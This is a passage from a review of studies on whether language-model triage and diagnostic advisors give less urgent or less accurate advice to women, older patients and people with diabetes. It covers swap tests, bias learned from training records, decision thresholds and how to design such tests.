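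DeepSeek's next highest ratios were 3.9 for neurological complaints and 2.4 for abdominal pain. Young and Matthews had also predicted a large gap for psychiatric complaints, but the ratio was only 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.20 for Gemini. The other three models showed no consistent pattern by complaint.

Chest pain is the textbook symptom of a heart attack, so atypical symptoms can't explain why these women got less urgent levels. Making a model better at recognising painless heart attacks would not fix this. Heart attacks are less common in women than in men of the same age, which could justify part of the difference. But chest pain that might be a heart attack warrants level 2 in either sex, so a modest difference in likelihood should rarely change the level.

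The disadvantage to women also varied with age. For all complaints together, Gemini's ratio rose from 0.91 among patients aged 18 to 44 to 1.66 at 45 to 64 and 2.13 at 65 and over. GPT-4.1 Nano's overall ratio was close to 1, but it rose from 0.80 in the youngest group to 1.68 in the oldest. DeepSeek's ratio was highest, at 2.90, among patients aged 45 to 64. The other two models showed no clear trend.

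Human doctors seem more likely to miss serious conditions in young women. In Pope and colleagues' study, women under 55 had much higher odds of being mistakenly discharged. Young and Matthews suggest that the models may be more likely to attribute an older woman's symptoms to a harmless cause, such as muscle pain or anxiety, than an older man's, but they did not test this.

A hospital that checked for a fault like DeepSeek's by comparing women's and men's outcomes at each level could easily miss it. Among patients the model put at level 3, 43% of women and 43% of men were admitted, transferred or died, and the rates for the two sexes were also close at every other level. A net shift of about four patients in 100, spread over five levels, is too small to change these rates much.

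### Heart diagnoses

Triage depends on which diagnoses an advisor considers. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) studied these diagnoses in two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They first asked each model to invent 15,000 patients with heart and blood vessel conditions. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. Men made up 90% of its heart failure patients, compared with about half of real ones.

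GPT-4o did somewhat better, with too many men in 11 conditions and too many women in the other four. Men made up 93% of its heart attack patients, compared with about 61% in US data. These results show which patients the models associate with a disease, but they don't show how the models would advise a real woman.

The second experiment is closer to advice. Krieger and colleagues took notes on 50 real patients with heart and blood vessel conditions and made a woman's and a man's version of each. They had GPT-4o list the ten most likely diagnoses, from most to least likely, 100 times for each version. They compared where the patient's actual discharge diagnosis appeared in the lists. Its position differed significantly between the two versions for 11 of the 50 notes.

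| Actual diagnosis | Average position, described as a woman | Average position, described as a man | Better for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the main artery that can burst) | 9.11 | 6.23 | Men |
| Atrial flutter (an abnormal heart rhythm) | 10.61 | 8.88 | Men |
| Carotid artery disease (narrowed neck arteries) | 5.66 | 4.14 | Men |
| Heart attack, STEMI | 2.75 | 2.02 | Men |
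| Cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) | 10.87 | 10.35 | Men |
| Heart attack, not STEMI | 10.91 | 10.47 | Men |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) | 1.25 | 1.05 | Men |
| Coronary artery disease | 3.06 | 3.03 | Men, barely |
| Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), first note | 1.42 | 1.98 | Women |
| Pulmonary embolism, second note | 10.04 | 10.52 | Women |
| Deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein) | 1.02 | 1.43 | Women |

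Each row is one patient, so the heart attack results come from two notes. GPT-4o's answers were worse for women in eight notes and worse for men in three. If GPT-4o had no overall bias, a split at least that uneven would occur a little under one time in four. The experiment is good evidence that the stated sex changed the answers for particular patients, but only weak evidence that GPT-4o gives women worse answers in general.

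Several of the differences would hardly matter in practice. GPT-4o ranked atrial fibrillation near the top of its list for both sexes. The heart attack without a STEMI pattern averaged below tenth place for both, which suggests that the researchers counted a missing diagnosis as eleventh and that GPT-4o usually left this one out. Missing the heart attack was a greater failure than ranking it differently by sex. The gap was largest for the aneurysm, but aneurysms of this kind are several times as common in men, which may explain part of it.

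Krieger and colleagues also checked how high GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder in the 11 affected notes. It ranked them higher for the woman in four: atrial fibrillation, atrial flutter, cardiomyopathy and the heart attack without a STEMI pattern. This resembles the human habit of putting a woman's heart symptoms down to anxiety. But the researchers looked only at notes that already showed a difference, and the other seven showed no significant difference in how high anxiety or panic disorder ranked.

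Two earlier studies raised similar concerns about models that OpenAI has since replaced. In *ChatGPT Exhibits Gender and Racial Biases in Acute Coronary Syndrome Management*, Zhang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 3.5 how to treat patients with acute coronary syndrome. It recommended an X-ray of the coronary arteries or a stress test for 88.3% of women and 99.2% of men. The entire gap came from patients with unstable angina, among whom it recommended a test for 60.5% of women and 95.5% of men. It recommended a test for every patient with either type of heart attack. The prompts gave the diagnosis, so the study provides little evidence on whether the model would recognise a heart problem from symptoms.

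In the other study, *Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk* (2024), Achtari, Salihu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a woman and a man with the same kind of chest pain and asked which was more likely to have narrowed coronary arteries. GPT-4 chose the woman in all five basic cases, but in only 11 of 25 when both patients also had the same psychiatric diagnosis. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sex, because the researchers made the women about 13 years older on average to give both patients nearly the same risk. They also recorded only one answer per case. A psychiatric history may lower GPT-4's estimate more for women than for men, but 30 answers from one old model can't establish this.

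### Tests that found no disadvantage, or the opposite

Lee and colleagues also used emergency records from Boston, and found that three of seven models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet) gave women significantly more urgent levels than men with the same details. Claude 3 Sonnet's average level was 2.68 for women and 2.95 for men, where a lower number is more urgent. That gap of 0.27 is far larger than DeepSeek's gap in the other direction, which would average about 0.04 if every flip were by one level.

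GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and o3-mini showed no significant effect of sex. Race widened some gaps. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave White men an average level of 3.05 and Native Hawaiian women 2.38. This preference runs against the usual inequalities in healthcare, so Lee and colleagues suspect that it comes from the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model how to behave. They did not test that explanation.

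Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health also found no significant effect of sex, but it included so few emergencies that it could have missed an effect limited to one kind of case.

The strongest null result concerns pain. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some on more than one setting, for 24 configurations in total. They used six short descriptions of acute pain and 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier study. Each case appeared with eight patient identities, combining four races and two sexes. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid.

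None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Women's pain ratings were not consistently higher or lower than men's. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the data ruled out a difference in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point, but for opioids a difference of several percentage points remains possible. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer only slightly more often than repeating the same question did.

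Severe pain can raise a patient's triage level, so this is good evidence against one way in which women might be triaged as less urgent, but it doesn't rule out others. Most of the cases involved an obvious source of pain, such as a broken thigh bone, cancer or recent surgery. A model could rate women's pain fairly and still be less likely to suggest a heart problem in a woman than in a man.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reported much more frequent changes, but they are harder to interpret. The researchers wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the first list of possible diagnoses. Four models listed five diagnoses each, and the researchers combined ten runs into one list per sex. The woman's list contained at least one diagnosis that the man's did not in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model.

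Two lists counted as different if even one of their five diagnoses was replaced, so the effect may be smaller than it sounds. On average, the lists overlapped about as much as they would with one replacement, or somewhat more. Tsintsiper and colleagues did not compare two sets of runs for the same sex, so the study doesn't show how often the lists would have differed anyway. Some of the difference is probably random, because the lists diverged more when the researchers turned up the setting that controls randomness. The study also measured only whether the lists differed, not which was correct or how urgently the patient should act.

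In their other experiment, they left out the patient's sex and had the models guess it. All four guessed male every time for cardiology and female every time for psychiatry. The 50 cases were spread over 44 specialties, so each of these results probably rests on one or two cases. But the cardiology result is consistent with the heart attack patients GPT-4o invented, who were nearly all men.

Dizziness is a useful symptom to test because it can be harmless or the only sign of a stroke. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, wrote 100 emergency cases and gave them to 12 models, first with a neutral patient and then with each of 33 social descriptions. The models answered yes-or-no questions on topics including the cause, brain scans and referral to mental health care.

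The largest changes were in mental health referrals, which the models recommended 12.2 percentage points less often for Black transgender women than for the neutral patient, and 7.7 points less often for homeless patients. Effects on other decisions were smaller. For example, the models recommended brain scans 4 points more often for patients described as having a low income. The effects that Tessler and colleagues highlight concern race, housing, income and transgender identity, so they don't show that models underrate dizziness in women as a group.

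### Why the studies disagree

Changing only the model can reverse which sex a bias disadvantages. EQUITRIAGE gave five models the same cases and instructions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned clearly against women while Nemotron leaned slightly against men. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) added details such as race, language or insurance to children's emergency cases. Across ten models, sensitivity to these details did not consistently fall with model size or medical training. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one from the same company.

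The studies also measure different things, so Tsintsiper and colleagues' 58% to 78% can't be compared directly with EQUITRIAGE's 10% to 12% for most models. Triage has only five levels, so a slight change in a model's assessment can move a borderline patient from one level to the next. The same change might move a pain score by a tenth of a point or replace the fifth diagnosis on a list. Tsintsiper and colleagues would count the replaced diagnosis as a difference, although the triage level might well be the same.

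Young and Matthews found an effect of sex in their triage study but none in their pain audit. Either the task or the models could explain the difference, because the two studies had no model in common. The pain audit used a later DeepSeek model instead of DeepSeek-V3.1, which had shown the clearest disadvantage to women in triage. Running the same models on both sets of cases would show whether the task or the model makes the difference.

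Clinical detail seems to matter as well. Tessler and colleagues found smaller differences between patients when the cases contained clearer diagnostic information. Unstable angina was the only condition for which ChatGPT 3.5 recommended a coronary X-ray or stress test less often for women, and its guidelines are less explicit than those for heart attacks. The model's advice on statins, which lower cholesterol, doesn't fit this pattern, though. For patients with STEMI, a type of heart attack, it recommended a high dose for 26% of women and 59% of men. If clearer cases do generally produce smaller differences, the stated group would affect advice most for patients without textbook signs, because their symptoms give less diagnostic information. A woman with nausea and weakness could then get worse advice both because her symptoms are unusual and because she is a woman.

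No study has tested that combination directly. EQUITRIAGE's results fit only partly, because the largest disadvantage arose with chest pain, a well-known warning sign. But chest pain also has many harmless causes, and the cases included no ECG or troponin result to help distinguish them from a heart attack. A direct test would swap the patient's sex in two sets of heart attack cases, one with chest pain and one without.

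How the text signals the patient's sex can also change the outcome. Young and Matthews ran extra versions of the triage cases, changing only the sex or only the name. In DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the sex gave a ratio of 1.57 against women. Changing only the name, to another of the same sex and race, produced almost no skew in either direction (1.02). Changing both sex and name gave the full ratio of 2.15. The stated sex therefore accounts for much of the effect in this model, and a matching name seems to strengthen it.

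In Gemini 3 Flash, changing only the patient's sex produced an even split, and the disadvantage to women appeared only when the name changed too. That comparison is less trustworthy because the researchers sent the extra versions through a different hosting service from the main test and seem to have compared them with the original answers. Answers flipped 18% to 19% of the time whichever detail they changed, compared with 11.7% when they changed sex and name together. The change of service probably caused many of these extra flips, which could easily have hidden a preference.

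A single name can also skew the results. In the Young and Matthews pain audit, one model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. The difference came almost entirely from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. Cases with the other name, Todd Walsh, got much the same ratings as everyone else's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man's name, the difference would have looked like an effect of race and sex. EQUITRIAGE drew its names from large pools, which makes this kind of error less likely.

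Lee and colleagues stated race and sex as labels, without using names. If developers have trained models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, these labels might prompt extra caution that a name would not. That could help explain why some models in their study favoured women and most non-White groups. The pain audit offers a little support for this, since the few significant differences within individual models favoured Black patients and appeared only when race was stated outright. But Lee and colleagues also used older models, so the wording may not be the reason.

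### Old age and diabetes

Very little research has tested whether stating that a patient is old changes the AI's advice. EQUITRIAGE reports results by age group, but it gave both copies of each case the same age. Its oldest group also combines 65-year-olds with 90-year-olds, although atypical presentations become more common over that range. The six acute pain cases in the pain audit involved patients aged 24 to 45, and Aljohani and colleagues studied only children. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* used 500 emergency cases and 23 patient groups defined by attributes such as gender identity, race, income and sexual orientation, but does not list age among them.

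Young and Matthews cite an exception, an emergency triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues in which several details, including age, homelessness and a psychiatric history, harmfully changed patients' priority. They don't give the size of the effect or say which ages were harmed. In the old GPT-4 study of coronary risk, when GPT-4 chose the woman as the patient at higher risk, its answer gave her greater age as a reason. This hints at an effect in the other direction, with greater age treated as a reason for concern.

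None of these swap tests varies whether the patient has diabetes. Some of the patients in EQUITRIAGE probably had it, since the cases listed each patient's history and medicines, but both copies of the case would then have mentioned it. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether adding "type 2 diabetes" to a description of nausea and weakness changes how likely a model is to suspect a heart problem. It might make a model less cautious if the model attributed the nausea to a diabetes drug or to blood sugar.

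The gap may exist partly because age and diabetes are harder to test than sex. In most triage cases, the right level is the same for a woman and a man, so researchers can treat a consistent difference in the AI's advice as a fault. Age and diabetes more often change how urgent the same symptoms are, so doctors would need to set the correct level for each version of a case before researchers could judge whether the AI was right to change its advice.

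## How training data and likely diagnoses can lower urgency

An AI advisor could learn to underestimate the urgency of a patient's condition from medical text, from records of how nurses triaged earlier patients, or from records that contain the wrong diagnosis. An advisor that lists sensible diagnoses can also misjudge urgency if it bases its advice on the most likely one. The evidence for these causes of error varies widely in strength, and little of it concerns heart attacks.

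### Medical text and the standard patient

Language models learn mainly from text, and medical text describes men somewhat more often than women. *Gender bias in clinical case reports* (Allotey, Allotey-Reidpath and Reidpath, 2017) examined 2,582 case reports that five leading medical journals published between 2011 and 2016, and found that 45% were about women. "Infarction" was among the ten most common disease terms in the subject headings for men (36 reports) but not for women (at most 21). This gap doesn't show that the journals neglect women's heart attacks, because the term also covers some strokes and men have more heart attacks than women.

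Text from the web has a similar skew. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched a public collection of web pages, books and papers that resembles the text developers use for training. Of the words for men or women that they found close to the names of 18 diseases, 56% referred to men.

Models seem to absorb associations between diseases and demographic groups from their training text. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for demographic groups in the Pile, a public training dataset. They then measured the probability that models trained only on the Pile assigned to sentences stating that a disease was common in a particular group. The models' rankings of the groups followed the counts in the text. For the 15 diseases with usable official figures, the rankings differed substantially from real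 US rates.

But counts in the text don't always predict what a model will do. Hispanic patients were underrepresented in the text about tuberculosis that Hansen and colleagues searched, yet GPT-4 overrepresented them in the tuberculosis cases it invented. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared the predictions of a small model for hospital notes with how often words such as "refused" and "cooperative" appeared in text about different racial groups. In 7 of 12 comparisons, the model leaned the opposite way from the text, which is about what chance would produce.

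A model may also exaggerate a mild imbalance in its training text. When it has to invent one typical patient, it may pick the more common sex nearly every time, which could explain why GPT-4o's invented heart attack patients were nearly all men.

These studies concern who the standard patient is. None counted symptoms, so they don't show whether training text underrepresents heart attacks without chest pain. It may contain many such cases, since doctors tend to publish unusual ones and many health websites warn about women's symptoms. Researchers could change the share of these cases in an open model's training text and check whether its triage changes. Without such a test, there is good evidence that models learn which groups go with which diseases, but only a plausible argument that this makes them underrate the urgency of cases without textbook signs.

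### Learning from nurses' decisions

A hospital can train a triage model on its own records to give each patient the triage level a nurse would probably have given. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, did this to test whether the patient's sex had influenced the nurses. They used records of 144,888 adult visits to the emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital between 2016 and 2021, and trained an open-weight language model, Mistral NeMo, on half of them. The records included the triage notes, vital signs, the patient's age and sex, and the nurse's sex and experience.

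On the other half of the visits, the model's levels agreed with the nurses' about as well as experts usually agree with each other. The weighted kappa was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. A second language model rewrote each of these records with the patient's sex switched. A doctor and a researcher checked 500 of the rewritten records and found no outright failures.

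The trained model gave the two versions different levels in 8.4% of pairs. When a man's record was changed to a woman's, the level became less urgent in 4.9% of cases and more urgent in 3.6%. When a woman's record was changed to a man's, it became less urgent in 3.8% and more urgent in 4.6%. The net shifts, 1.3 and 0.8 percentage points, are separate estimates of the same difference, so they shouldn't be added. Overall, the woman's version was rated less urgent about 1.1 points more often than the man's (confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3). The same method gave 2.2 points on records from Boston.

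Swapping the patient's sex in both directions also guards against mistaking side effects of the rewriting for effects of sex. In one variation, the researchers removed the sex field and changed only the wording of the notes. The model then tended to rate the rewritten record as more urgent, by a net 10 to 12 points, whichever way the sex had changed. That increase can't be an effect of sex, and it would have obscured the real effect if they had tested only one direction.

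The result is evidence about the nurses because the model learned triage from their decisions. The bias could instead have come from the model's earlier training on general text, so Guerra-Adames and colleagues also trained a smaller model only on Bordeaux records. Changing the patient from a man to a woman lowered the urgency rating more often than the reverse change did, by 1.0 point in the smaller model and 1.1 in Mistral NeMo. The gap for raised ratings was 0.4 points in the smaller model and 1.0 in Mistral NeMo. General text may therefore contribute to the bias, but most of the difference seems to come from the triage records. The two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison is only rough.

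The disadvantage to women appeared in records where the nurse was a woman and was close to zero where the nurse was a man. A bias from general text should not depend on who did the triage. However, male nurses saw only about a fifth of the patients, so the figures for them are less precise. *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (2025), an earlier paper on Bordeaux triage by the same team, also found a stronger bias with female nurses and with patients who reported more pain, and a weaker one with more experienced nurses.

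The result is also evidence about any AI advisor that a hospital trains this way. A model that imitates nurses well will imitate any bias they have, and a hospital that measures only how often the model agrees with the nurses will count that as success. Guerra-Adames and colleagues removed all mention of sex from the Boston data and retrained the model. The average gap between men's and women's levels fell from 0.033 of a level to almost nothing, while agreement with the nurses rose slightly. Mentions of sex had therefore produced the gap without helping the model predict the nurses' decisions.

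The records can't show whether the nurses were wrong, because nurses see things that never reach the notes, such as grey skin or obvious distress. If men tended to look sicker than women with the same notes, nurses would rightly have rated the men as more urgent, and the model would have learned to treat "male" as a sign of illness. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that differences in illness between men and women can't explain their result, because both versions of a record contain the same facts. The test pairs do contain the same facts, but the model learned what sex predicts from real men and women, who may have differed in ways nobody wrote down. The researchers describe the finding as evidence about records and call for doctors to rate the switched notes without knowing the patient's sex.

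The effect was also small. The difference of 1.1 points is about a quarter of the one Young and Matthews found in DeepSeek-V3.1, a general-purpose model, although their mix of cases was different. On average, the woman's version of a note was rated only 0.011 of a level less urgent. Common words in the notes where the switch changed the rating included chest and abdominal pain, nausea and weakness, which would fit a larger effect for unclear symptoms. But this comes from word clouds, and the same words may be just as common in notes where the rating didn't change. The study provides good evidence that triage records can pass on a small disadvantage to women, but very little evidence about heart attacks without chest pain.

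### Records that contain the wrong diagnosis

A model can also learn from the diagnosis at the end of a visit instead of the nurse's triage level. This seems safer because doctors have had time to do tests, but the diagnosis may still be wrong, and errors are likely to be most common in patients without textbook signs.

Suppose 1,000 people come to a hospital with nausea and a burning feeling in the upper abdomen. Forty are having a heart attack and the other 960 have acid reflux. Doctors recognise 24 of the heart attacks and record the other 16 as reflux. A model trained on these records learns to classify patients as the doctors did. A better model, if one existed, would recognise all 40 heart attacks.

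| Model | Score against the hospital's records | What it really does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the doctors' errors | Finds 24 of 24 heart attacks, with no false alarms | Finds 24 of 40 heart attacks |
| Recognises every heart attack | Finds 24 of 24 heart attacks, with 16 false alarms | Finds 40 of 40 heart attacks, with no false alarms |

The model that misses 16 heart attacks gets a perfect score, and the better model seems to overtriage. If the developers use this score to choose between them, they will choose the worse model.

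The score can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose 20 of the heart attacks are in men and 20 in women, and doctors recognise 15 of the men's and 9 of the women's. The model that repeats their errors has a true sensitivity of 75% for men and 45% for women, but it scores 100% for both when measured against the records.

*Accounting for bias in medical data* (Smith, 2024) describes a University of Michigan study that compared White and Black emergency patients of the same age and sex, with the same complaints and triage level. Testing rates were up to 4.5% higher for the White patients. If training data treat untested patients as healthy, a larger share of sick Black patients than of sick White patients will be wrongly labelled healthy.

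The other study simulated the damage by relabelling some sick patients as untested and healthy, then training a model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did worse than random guessing. With a correction for the false labels, it could tell patients with and without sepsis apart about 60% of the time, as well as a model trained on accurate labels. The simulation shows that wrong labels can ruin a model, but not how much harm real records do, because the researchers chose how many labels to falsify.

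No comparable study has tested women's heart attacks. *Hurtful Words* (2020) comes closest. It studied a language model for scientific papers that was trained further on hospital notes. The extra training made the model more likely to predict male pronouns, consistent with the proportions of men and women who had the same conditions in the notes. Heart disease was more common among men in those notes, and the paper connects this with earlier research on underdiagnosis in women. The notes can't show how much of the difference is due to underdiagnosis and how much is a real difference in disease.

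This mechanism is almost certainly real, because a model can't learn to recognize a heart attack from a case labeled as reflux in its training data. It is unknown how much this affects general chatbots, which learn from many kinds of text as well as patient records.

### From the likeliest diagnosis to the advice

After identifying possible diagnoses, an advisor has to decide how soon the patient should act. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, studied this step with a single description of a headache. The patient has had a constant headache for two weeks that painkillers don't relieve, with blurred vision, spots before the eyes and nausea most mornings. These are textbook signs of raised pressure inside the skull, so any difference in advice between patients comes from their stated group rather than from an atypical presentation.

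Wong added one sentence giving the patient's age (25, 38 or 65) and sex, which made six versions. A seventh gave the age as 38 and left out the sex. Each of three models received every version 30 times, for 630 trials in total. In each trial, the model had to give a diagnosis, a severity score and one of three actions: emergency room, doctor's appointment or self-care. The table shows how often the models chose the emergency room.

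| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At age 25, the gap between women and men was very large and statistically significant in Claude and GPT (p < 0.001 for each). The paper's abstract gives the same p-value for Gemini, but its table gives 0.011. That is below Wong's threshold of 0.0167, which corrects for three comparisons per model, but above the 0.0056 needed to correct for all nine. At 38, Gemini's gap is much clearer (p < 0.001), while GPT's isn't significant (p = 0.080). At 65, no model treated women and men differently.

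Wong attributes this to the models settling on idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a diagnosis common in young women. In this condition, pressure inside the skull rises without a tumour or other visible cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men, and mainly affects women of childbearing age. Specialists usually treat it without admitting the patient to hospital, but it can permanently damage sight. Gemini gave this diagnosis to every woman aged 25 or 38, 77% of men aged 25, 27% of men aged 38, and nobody aged 65.

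The age pattern fits this explanation well. A model that simply rated symptoms as less urgent in women should have done so for 65-year-old women too. The severity scores also fit. They stayed between 7 and 9 out of 10 for every version, so the models did not treat the young women's symptoms as trivial.

But diagnosis doesn't explain everything. Wong suggests that the models sent men to the emergency room because they also listed a tumour or other mass as a possible cause. Yet Gemini mentioned a mass for 87% of women aged 25 and 97% of men, and sent none of the women. GPT mentioned one in only 10 of its 30 answers for men aged 25 but sent 20 of them. Claude gave most women aged 38 the same diagnosis as the younger women, but sent all the 38-year-olds. A model's stated diagnosis also may not have determined its advice. A better test would state the diagnosis in the prompt and change only the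 patient's sex. If the gap disappeared, the diagnosis would be the likely cause.

Wong used only one description, so the 30 trials per version show how consistently a model answers one message, not how it treats headaches in general. Wong argues that the symptoms need urgent investigation in anyone, but the study had no clinicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the models sent too few women or too many men. Many of the "doctor's appointment" answers for women also called for urgent or prompt assessment, so part of the gap may come from using only three categories. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the same problem with the test of ChatGPT Health. The experiment is strong evidence that changing the stated sex can reverse a model's advice in a particular case, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

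### When a difference in risk should change the advice

Young women are more likely than young men to have idiopathic intracranial hypertension, so a model that ignored this difference would diagnose less accurately. Whether the difference should also affect urgency depends on how likely the patient is to have any emergency, and on how much harm would come from overestimating or underestimating the urgency.

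Let p be the chance of an emergency, C_miss the cost of keeping an emergency patient at home, and C_over the cost of a needless visit. Staying at home has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Going to hospital has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over, because the visit is needless only if there is no emergency. Going is the better choice when

p > C_over / (C_over + C_miss).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless visit, a patient should go in when the chance of a serious condition is above 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose a woman's chance of a heart attack is 3% and a man's with the same symptoms is 6%. Keeping 1,000 such women at home would miss 30 heart attacks, which is as bad as 3,000 needless visits, while sending them all would cause only 970 needless visits. For 1,000 such men, keeping them home would be as bad as 6,000 needless visits, and sending them would cause 940. Both the woman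 and the man should therefore go, even though his risk is twice hers.

The advice should differ only if the threshold for recommending a visit falls between the two risks. For risks of 3% and 6%, a miss would have to be about 16 to 32 times as bad as a needless visit. That ratio is a value judgement that depends on the condition and how much harm a delay would do. Few people would set it that low for a heart attack, but people might for an illness that can safely wait a day.

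Base rates are useful when they move a patient's risk across the threshold. For example, dizziness justifies a brain scan at age 80 but not at 30. Advice could also properly differ between men and women if their risks were on opposite sides of 1%, but the advisor would then miss most emergencies in the lower-risk group.

An advisor misuses base rates when it picks the most likely diagnosis and sets the urgency for that diagnosis alone. A patient with a 94% chance of reflux and a 6% chance of a heart attack should still go to hospital. The most likely diagnosis may also need urgent care itself, as idiopathic intracranial hypertension does when it threatens sight. A group at lower risk of one dangerous cause can also be at higher risk of another. Wong lists a clot in the veins of the brain as another possible cause of the headache, and such clots are more common in young women than in young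 men, partly because of pregnancy and the contraceptive pill.

A base rate can also be too low because the records behind it leave out missed diagnoses. If 1.6% of women with certain symptoms are having a heart attack but doctors diagnose only half of those heart attacks, the recorded rate is 0.8%. An advisor that relies on the records will put women with these symptoms just below the threshold and tell them to stay at home. Some of those having a heart attack will recover without a diagnosis, so the recorded rate may fall further.

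Wong recommends judging urgency by the severity of the symptoms, entirely separately from diagnosis. That would probably have helped the 25-year-old women, but it goes too far. A heart attack may cause only mild discomfort, and a patient with that discomfort needs to go to hospital because of its possible cause. An advisor should still consider diagnoses, but base the urgency on the combined probability of the dangerous ones.

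### Advice that stays fixed on the first complaint

The rule works only if the advisor revises its estimate of the chance of an emergency as it learns more. A patient who starts with "I feel sick and weak" may mention her diabetes, sweating and jaw ache several questions later. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such later details in triage.

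Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, had to assign an ESI level at five points in conversations between a nurse and a patient. The first point came after four turns, when the patient had stated the main complaint, and the last came at the end of the conversation. Language models generated 425 of the conversations from real emergency records, and two experienced emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

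The models' weighted kappa with the correct level was 0.59 to 0.70 when they received a complete written record. In the generated conversations, it was 0.32 to 0.47 after the main complaint and no better at the end. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on complete records, fell from 0.39 to 0.35 over the conversation. Deleting the opening turns reduced early agreement by 0.02 to 0.21, but deleting the middle of the conversation made almost no difference.

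Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the main complaint. The complaint's position at the start doesn't seem to be the cause, because moving it to the end left the final results about the same. Removing the opening turns also had no clear effect on the final agreement of three models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The models could often work out the complaint from the rest of the conversation, so they may have relied on it wherever they found it.

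The models noticed the later details. When asked to list warning signs after the opening turns, Claude and GPT both identified an average of 3.8 in the most urgent generated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct urgency level became less probable as the conversation went on. So a model that can name a warning sign may still not raise the urgency in response. This resembles premature closure in human doctors, although the experiment doesn't show that the causes are the same.

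Three clinicians judged 50 of the generated conversations, choosing when to decide. They tended to wait longer than the models and did far better, with a weighted kappa between 0.89 and 0.94, compared with 0.30 for the best model. The clinicians' scores are higher than the 0.61 to 0.81 that Guerra-Adames and colleagues cite for agreement between experts on triage scales, so the generated conversations may make the right triage level unusually obvious to a clinician. That would make the models' failure more striking, but the gap could be smaller with real patients. The models did better on conversations that clinicians had written, with a final weighted kappa between 0.48 and 0.63, though the later turns still didn't clearly improve their performance.

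All six models undertriaged patients who belonged at level 1, and they put many of the less urgent patients at level 2 or 3. If a heart attack causes only nausea and weakness, a model may assign level 3, which would suit a stomach complaint. This is an inference, because Srirag and colleagues did not report results by sex, age or diabetes, or for atypical cases. The possibility is worrying for older people and people with diabetes, whose medical history may be the strongest reason to suspect a heart problem and often comes up only after the main complaint.

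Wong suggests that a longer conversation might reduce the effect of a patient's sex, because the model would have more information than in a single message. The triage conversations give some reason to doubt this, since more information did not improve the models' decisions. But those models only read conversations in which a nurse asked the questions, and a model that chose its own questions might use the answers better.

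## How to test an AI advisor for missed emergencies by patient group

Most tests of AI advisors either change a patient's stated sex and keep the symptoms fixed, or compare emergencies that are easy to recognise with harder ones. A test for missed emergencies in women, older people and people with diabetes has to do both, using the same diseases throughout.

### Why swapping the patient's sex is not enough

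Suppose an AI advisor ignores the patient's sex. It sends 95% of people to hospital if their heart attack causes chest pain, and 60% if it doesn't. In Canto and colleagues' US registry, 42% of women and 31% of men with heart attacks had no chest pain. The advisor's sensitivity for women is then

0.58 × 95% + 0.42 × 60% = 80%,

and for men it is

0.69 × 95% + 0.31 × 60% = 84%.

The advisor misses the emergency in about 20 of every 100 women and 16 of every 100 men, but its flip rate on counterfactual pairs would be zero.

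The table applies the same rates, 95% with the sign and 60% without it, to different sets of patients. The gap of about four points arises because women lack the sign 11 points more often and the advisor does 35 points worse without it (0.11 × 0.35 = 0.039). The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which symptom frequencies the tester uses.

| Patients and sign | Women with the sign | Men with the sign | Women's heart attacks caught | Men's heart attacks caught |
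|---|---|---|---|---|
| US registry, any chest pain | 58% | 69% | 80% | 84% |
| Augsburg interviews, any chest pain | 76% | 78% | 87% | 87% |
| Edinburgh interviews, any chest pain | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
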